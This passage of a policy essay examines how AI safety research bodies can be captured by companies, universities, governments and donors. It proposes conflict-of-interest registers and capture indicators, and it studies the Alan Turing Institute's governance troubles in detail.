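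In their count, Strauss, Moure and colleagues found little in AI company papers about problems that appear after a product's release. Bo and colleagues write that, until very recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated on what models can do and how they behave, and did less work on how real people use them. They add that company papers receive more citations than academic ones, so a company's choice of topics can influence researchers it has never paid.

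Companies have an innocent reason for their research priorities, since they have to know what a model can do before releasing it. But an intermediary that simply follows the most cited research will adopt those priorities too.

In a study by Bo and colleagues, published in August 2026, some interviewees worried about commercial influence on the field or doubted that company research was rigorous and neutral. One wanted companies to behave more like academics when they do risky research. Interviewees also valued the companies' data and talented staff. The study was mainly about research with human subjects, so it can't show how widespread these worries are.

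Supervisors and funders can also cause self-censorship. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mostly about benchmark scores, planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while slipping in the questions the student thought important. Bo and colleagues also point out that a grant call written in technical language can discourage people from proposing studies of human behaviour. A body that wants such proposals should say so in the call.

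Bo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. An intermediary can do the same for its staff, reviewers and grantees by keeping a public register of their ties to companies. The register should cover perhaps the past five years and include grants, consulting, shares and jobs. It should also list free computing credits and special access to models, which can matter more to an AI researcher than a small grant.

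### When researchers leave for a company

Staff moves are hard to judge because they also spread expertise. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 after a change of government. Geoffrey Irving moved in the other direction, from Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute. Neither move is evidence of capture, and banning such moves would deprive safety bodies of people who understand frontier models.

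The danger to independence begins before anyone changes jobs. A researcher who assesses a company's model in March and hopes to apply for a job there in September may write a gentler report without intending to. Nobody will connect the report to her application unless they compare the dates. If most of her former colleagues now work at the company, she may also think of its staff as her future team.

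So a body should record where departing staff go, how soon after their last assessment they leave, and which company they were assessing. It can't count on contracts to stop them from joining that company, since California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. It can require staff to tell the director when they start talking to a company about a job, and take them off that company's projects the same day. The director should make the same disclosure to the board.

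### Why a small body can't rely on outcomes

The obvious way to look for capture is to compare results, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. A small body will rarely have enough studies for this. Suppose 30 of its 40 company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor, compared with 22 of 40 similar studies that had other funding. The relative risk is

(30/40) / (22/40) = 0.75 / 0.55 = 1.36.

This is slightly more than the gap in medical conclusions. But the standard error of its natural logarithm is

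√(1/30 − 1/40 + 1/22 − 1/40) ≈ 0.17,

which gives a 95% interval from 1.36 × *e*^(−1.96 × 0.17) to 1.36 × *e*^(1.96 × 0.17), or about 0.98 to 1.90. The sponsored studies could be almost twice as likely to favour the sponsor, or no more likely at all. The companies could truthfully say that the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their critics could truthfully say that it was as large as the one in medicine.

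The body would need roughly 90 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If each of the 11 grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round led to one study, getting 90 sponsored studies would take more than eight such rounds. The founder would wait years and, even if a clear difference appeared, couldn't tell whether it came from the choice of questions, the choice of people or pressure over the text.

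Records of the process can show much sooner whether a company has captured a research body. If a company deletes a report's main conclusion in breach of its contract, that one case is enough evidence without statistical analysis.

### Indicators, thresholds and remedies

The thresholds in the next table are suggestions, and no study has tested them. Reaching one should start an inquiry but doesn't prove capture, since there may be a harmless explanation. The founder should agree on the thresholds with the companies and universities before the first project, when nobody knows who will look bad if one is reached.

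| Indicator | When to investigate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected topics | Over two rounds, the committee funds proposals that could hurt a sponsor at less than half the rate of others with similar scores | An outside panel rereads the rejections and can fund some from reserved money |
| Committee members' ties | More than a quarter have had a job or money from a sponsoring company in the past three years | Fill the next vacancies with people who have no such ties |
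| Refused access | A company refuses two requests in a row from a group that criticised it, or takes twice as long as before to answer | Take the refusals to the agreed arbiter and publish the outcome |
| Delays | Any paper waits past the agreed comment period, or unfavourable papers typically take ten working days longer than favourable ones | Release papers automatically at the deadline, except for details that would help an attacker |
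| Redactions | A company removes any result or conclusion, or researchers dispute cuts in more than a quarter of reports | The arbiter reviews the cuts, and the body publishes how many there were and why |
| Staff moves | More than a fifth of research staff leave for companies they assessed within two years, or anyone hides job talks | A colleague without such plans rechecks the person's assessments from the past year |
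| Softened findings | Two people say in a yearly anonymous survey that they dropped a question or toned down a finding to please a company | An outside interviewer looks into it, and another group studies the dropped question |

Small samples can be misleading here too, especially when looking at which topics a fund rejects. Suppose a fund normally accepts 30% of proposals and rejects all eight that could embarrass a company. If the topic made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%, which is low enough to justify reading the files. The AI Safety Fund accepted only about 11% of proposals in its second round. At that rate, a fund would reject all eight about 39% of the time by chance, and the probability would fall below 5% only after 26 rejections in a row. A very selective fund should therefore examine the reasons for rejection as well as the numbers.

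Someone without a stake in the decisions has to classify the proposals before the committee sees them. Otherwise, staff could decide afterwards that a rejected proposal hadn't been awkward for the company. Two outsiders could label the proposals separately, which would show how often they disagreed.

To detect softened findings, the body can supplement the survey by keeping the first complete draft of every report, so that an outside reader could compare a few drafts with the published versions each year. If "the model concealed its errors" became "the model's reporting was sometimes incomplete", the reader should ask who suggested the change and what evidence supported it. Sometimes the company corrects a real exaggeration, so the number of edits matters less than whether nearly all of them soften the findings.

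The person who keeps these records shouldn't depend on the director for promotion, because the director may want to please a company. An independent board member could appoint the record keeper, and the institution could publish the yearly totals. Outside reviewers should still be able to see the underlying files in confidence, without waiting for a lawsuit.

Companies will learn where the thresholds are. A company with 30 days to comment may reply on day 29 every time, and a director may fund one harmless study on an awkward subject to improve the figures. To make this harder, an outside reviewer could pick a few projects at random each year and follow them from first proposal to final paper, reading the emails and talking to the people involved.

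## Capture by universities, philanthropic funders and governments

An intermediary that stays independent of companies can still serve somebody else's interests. Universities can take it over without anyone noticing, because they supply most of the researchers and people expect them to be impartial.

Suppose a safety fund with £10 million a year starts by giving £2 million to each of its five member universities, and each hires researchers with the money. Two years later a sixth university has a better project, but funding it would mean dismissing some of those researchers. The fund's committee members will need each other's votes next year, so they renew all five grants, and after a few rounds the equal split becomes customary.

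Research topics drift in a similar way. A doctoral student needs publishable papers, and reviewers reward new ideas. Running the same safety test on every new model is dull and hard to publish, even if developers need it more. An academic can also spend two years on a question about a company's model without harming her career, but the company may have withdrawn the model by then.

Avoiding capture by universities doesn't require academics to do whatever developers ask. Academic freedom protects a researcher's right to choose her methods, reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it, but it doesn't entitle her university to a fixed share of a common budget or a veto over how others spend their shares. If a fund asked for theory, a theorem with no practical use for ten years is a good result. But if the fund promised tools that developers could use within a year and keeps paying for theorems,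 the universities have changed its purpose to suit themselves.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The best-documented case is the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Safety is only part of its work, but it connects universities with companies and government much as a safety intermediary would.

In 2014 the British government promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes public research money, held a competition among more than 20 universities and chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. The five universities and EPSRC founded the institute in 2015, and the government added AI to its remit in 2017.

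The harshest detailed criticism of the Alan Turing Institute is an essay, *How not to build an AI Institute* (Muffett, 2025), which relies heavily on anonymous insiders. It traces most of the institute's problems to EPSRC's decision to give the universities control of it. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. One former employee said that some treated it as "a fancy coffee room".

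Each university also appointed a liaison director, whose real job, according to the essay, was to win the university as much money as possible. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, or £1.96 per pound paid in. Newer members paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million, or under 50p per pound.

These figures suggest favouritism but don't prove it. A grant isn't profit, because the university has to spend it on research. EPSRC had also chosen the founders in a competition, so they might have won most of the money on merit. Evidence that newer members had lost with equally good proposals would be more damaging. But according to the essay, the founders held most of the board seats, which would have made it hard for anyone else to trust the result.

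The institute also took on commercial work because the universities wanted income. It forecast demand for British Airways flights and improved game recommendations for Samsung phones. Companies could have hired academics directly for such projects, and it isn't obvious why a national institute should do them. An intermediary that earns money for its member universities can look to outsiders as if it serves industry well.

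The essay also blames senior academics for missing the rise of language models. The institute's 66-page 2023 strategy mentioned language models once, and only one of the 25 people on its three advisory boards worked for a frontier developer. The institute's senior researchers replied that the models had surprised the whole world. That is a weak excuse, since British newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

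Being wrong about a technology isn't capture, though, and at least some of the academics seem to have been right. Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who was involved with the institute from the start, recalls in his slides *Ten Years of Turing* (2025) that Edinburgh lost the chance to build an early language model because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of text. If he remembers correctly, the institute's problem was less that academics lacked foresight than that it failed to back the ones who had it.

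The complaint about slow delivery has better support. The essay cites a former government insider who said that the institute took 18 months over a Covid analysis that a competent team could have finished in one month, and that the pandemic was over by the time it was done. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but parts of government also told an official review that the institute couldn't always respond fast enough. The same review praised a different Covid project, a health data laboratory that the institute ran with the Royal Statistical Society.

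### What the official review found

In that review, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel saw strong evidence of high-quality research and recommended that public funding continue, with at least £15 million a year for core costs. Companies told the panel that the institute gave them a convenient single point of contact with academics at many universities.

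The panel objected mainly to how the institute made decisions. Its founding agreement gave every board member a veto, which made change slow and difficult. The founding universities risked being over-represented, and they no longer paid any of the core funding. The arrangement failed the neutrality test because the universities could block anything they disliked.

Some academics elsewhere complained that the institute competed with them for grants and contracts. The panel wanted it instead to introduce companies to any suitable university and then let them work together without it.

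The funder and the institute were also at fault. EPSRC had recently been giving the institute its core funding one year at a time, which the panel thought had prevented it from planning. Crowcroft also complains about money arriving in "dribs and drabs", and calls the original set-up exclusive and fragmented. Staff at the institute filled in timesheets inconsistently, so auditors couldn't confirm that the staff costs it charged to some public projects matched the hours worked.

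The panel made further core funding conditional on new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. Jean Innes, then the chief executive, replied in March 2024 that the institute had already updated its constitution as the panel required. The essay, published a year later, still described the founders as having a majority and veto rights. The institute could have resolved this discrepancy by publishing a one-page list of board seats and voting rules on its website. Any intermediary should publish such a list, even when there is no dispute.

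### The government's turn to defence

By spring 2025 staff were already in dispute with the institute, which was preparing for redundancies and planned to cut about a quarter of its projects. Innes defended its achievements but said it needed to focus on a few practical problems, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. BusinessCloud describes governance problems, strategic tensions and staff unrest in one of the most turbulent periods in the institute's history. The dispute began before ministers publicly demanded more defence work, so it can't have been simply a protest against that demand.

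In July 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's leaders that defence and security should be at the core of its work, and suggested changing the leadership team. Further government investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision, according to Slashdot's *UK Minister Tells Turing AI Institute To Focus On Defense*, which relays a BBC report.

Kyle had little formal power to insist. Ministers didn't choose the institute's chair or chief executive and had no say in its strategy or governance, as UnHerd (2025) pointed out. Most of the power lay with EPSRC. But EPSRC spends the government's money, and the institute soon promised to do more defence work. In September Innes announced she was stepping down, saying it was the right time for new leadership. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) linked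 the announcement to a transformation programme that followed government pressure.

Kyle had a reasonable case. An elected government is entitled to decide what public money should buy, and even the hostile essay described the institute's defence and security programme as its best part. The critics objected mainly to how much other work might disappear. In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that making defence virtually the institute's only subject would be a "perversion" of its original mission. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham warned that many researchers might no longer be able to contribute, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO* was leaving.

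The institute replied that it would also continue its high-impact environment and health work where this supported the government's missions and the interests of its private and philanthropic funders.

Neither kind of capture excuses the other. The universities' vetoes slowed change, whereas the government forced change by threatening to withhold money. Bad governance justified removing the vetoes, but it didn't justify choosing defence over health. Someone can also dislike military research without wanting the founding universities back in charge. In his slides, Crowcroft calls autonomous weapons unethical. Academic freedom allows that kind of criticism of an institute's new direction, and the critic doesn't need a veto to make it.

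The next official review mixed the two issues. In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder that includes EPSRC, announced that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI praised the science, but its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The earlier panel had supported work on defence, the environment and health, so the poor mark for alignment may partly reflect how much the government's priorities had changed since then. The recommendation to bring back external scientific advice is easier to defend, because it would help protect the institute no matter which side was trying to take over.

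The chair, Doug Gurr, resigned in April, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*. It also says that the Charity Commission had closed a case about the institute in March with formal advice and would keep monitoring its governance.

George Williamson, the new chief executive, has made national resilience the priority, which he interprets fairly broadly. He told The Guardian that climate problems are part of national security, and he wants Britain to build smaller language models of its own, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. In October the institute advertised for a scientist to lead such work. The advertisement, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, lists the environment, sustainability, defence and fundamental AI research as mission areas, but not health. This omission is consistent with the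 critics' fears, though one job advertisement doesn't establish the institute's strategy.

On 30 November a review found that the Alan Turing Institute had made "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Progress towards the government's goals doesn't show that the institute has become more independent, though.

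Governments can redirect other bodies in the same way, as the US administration did with the NIST consortium. Crowcroft also complains of "noisy side channels from government" that undermined research independence. Such informal pressure is harder to resist than an open demand because nobody can answer it in public.

### A few philanthropic donors

Philanthropic funding gave the Alan Turing Institute a reason to continue some work that was no longer a government priority. For example, the Lloyd's Register Foundation had given it £10 million to set up a programme on data-driven engineering. Independent AI safety research relies on philanthropy much more than the Institute does, so donors can have more control over it.

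Much of the money comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

There is no complete public account of each donor's current share of AI safety funding. The blogger Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, more than four times the $10 million that the US AI Safety Institute had the following year. Government and company funding has since grown, so these figures don't show the big donors' current share. A founder can still ask every organisation that applies to join what percentage of its income comes from its largest donor, and publish the answers.

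Some donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn and Schmidt later donated to the AI Safety Fund. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company.

A donor with shares in a company gains if the public trusts that company, so an intermediary's public register of company ties should cover its donors too. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding. Several of these donors were worried about AI before Anthropic existed and may have invested for the same reason they donated. METR, which depends mainly on philanthropy, has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning.

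The narrow agenda is probably the bigger problem. Donors who care most about catastrophic risks will favour research on deception, loss of control and biological weapons. A psychologist who wants to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers may find that none of these donors considers the work AI safety. Researchers learn what donors like, and students choose thesis topics accordingly.

Having several funders helps only if they think differently. Suppose an unusual but good proposal has an 80% chance of rejection at each of three foundations. If they decide independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or about 51%. If they all follow the same adviser, it is 80%. In a small field where funders know each other and read the same reports, the chance may be closer to 80%.

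The donors' best defence is that they paid for the work when hardly anyone else would. Governments took little interest in the dangers of advanced AI before 2023, and a company is an awkward source of money for an organisation that tests its models. Without philanthropy, governments and companies would have fewer experienced evaluators to call on now. Philanthropists can also take risks that a public funder would struggle to justify.

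But early donors can disappear suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large investor in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, and so did its charitable Future Fund, which had promised well over $100 million to various causes. Some AI safety researchers lost grants they had been counting on. A founder should therefore start looking for the next donors at once.

### Remedies and their side effects

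Each of the main remedies for capture by one side can make it easier for another side to take over.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition beyond the members | Universities dividing the money by custom | Delays and wasted applications |
| Developers as advisers without votes | Research that no developer can use | Company influence over the choice of questions |
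| Fixed terms for members and board seats | Founders keeping power they no longer earn | Short-term planning, or a quick takeover |
| Outside reviews with power to close the body | A body that survives without being useful | Pressure from whoever appoints the reviewers |
| Several public funders | Dependence on one agency's priorities | A vague mission that tries to please them all |

Open competition would do most to stop universities from sharing the money among themselves, but it is expensive. UKRI says very high numbers of applications for some of its calls lead to low success rates, and from October 2026 it is changing how it assesses grants. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* includes a measure to work with research organisations to manage demand for busy calls. If that means each university chooses its own entrants, outsiders' own departments may judge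 them less fairly than UKRI would.

A witness from a public body told the UK Parliament that the body should rely less on massively oversubscribed competitions and build strategic partnerships instead. That would save a lot of wasted effort, but the Turing also began as a partnership with chosen universities. A safety fund could keep the competition open, ask for two pages at first, and request full proposals only from applicants likely to win. It should publish the success rates of members and outsiders whose proposals received similar review scores.

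Developers can tell academics which results they could use, and one frontier company employee among 25 advisers wasn't enough at the Turing. Giving companies a large share of the votes would make the academics drift less, but it would also make a study that could embarrass a developer much harder to approve. Suppose a nine-member committee has five members from universities, two from companies and two others. The universities can choose every project. If two of their seats go to companies, the companies will have four votes and need only one ally for a majority.

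It is safer for the committee to ask developers in writing what they would change in response to each possible result of a shortlisted project. The committee can publish the answers and make its own decision. If a company says it would change nothing, the project may be useless to it, or the company may not want to know the result. A researcher from a different company or a government institute could help the committee tell which.

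The Turing's founders should have had fixed terms, because their powers outlasted their payments. A university's special rights should end when its contribution does, and every member's place should come up for renewal after perhaps five years. Annual renewal would bring back the planning problem that EPSRC created. If all the board members' terms end together, a minister or a large donor needs only one opportunity to replace them all.

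Reviewers should be able to close a failing programme and keep a good one. In 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said the Turing should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025). Official reviewers have preferred setting conditions to closing the institute, and Crowcroft says the first official review was two years late. Closing the whole institute would have been wasteful. The 2023 panel thought that no university and few companies could match its software engineering team.

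The reviewers also need to be independent of the government. Two of the seven people on the 2023 panel worked for the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The panel still supported environment and health work, so those two don't seem to have steered it, but a body that can close an institute should not leave its reviewers' independence to chance. Universities, funders and outside experts could each choose some of the reviewers. The reviewers should judge the institute against goals agreed at the start of the period, and any new goals should apply only to the next one.

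A body with several public funders can survive one agency's change of mind, but each funder may also give it another job. Before the Turing opened, the government announced that the institute would help allocate money for financial technology, and the Turing later acquired a data ethics group. Separate budgets can help. For 2026–27, UKRI has allocated £3,653 million to curiosity-driven research and £1,924 million to strategic government and societal priorities. An intermediary could similarly keep government commissions in their own account, so that more defence work doesn't automatically mean less of other work. If the government wants mostly defence research, it could pay for a separate institute, as Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* suggests.

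Public money doesn't always reduce dependence on companies, either. The British government's autumn 2026 Budget included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the initiative will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, they will supply more than half of its resources, at the value put on the credits. An intermediary with three government departments among its funders could still need a company's permission to start work.
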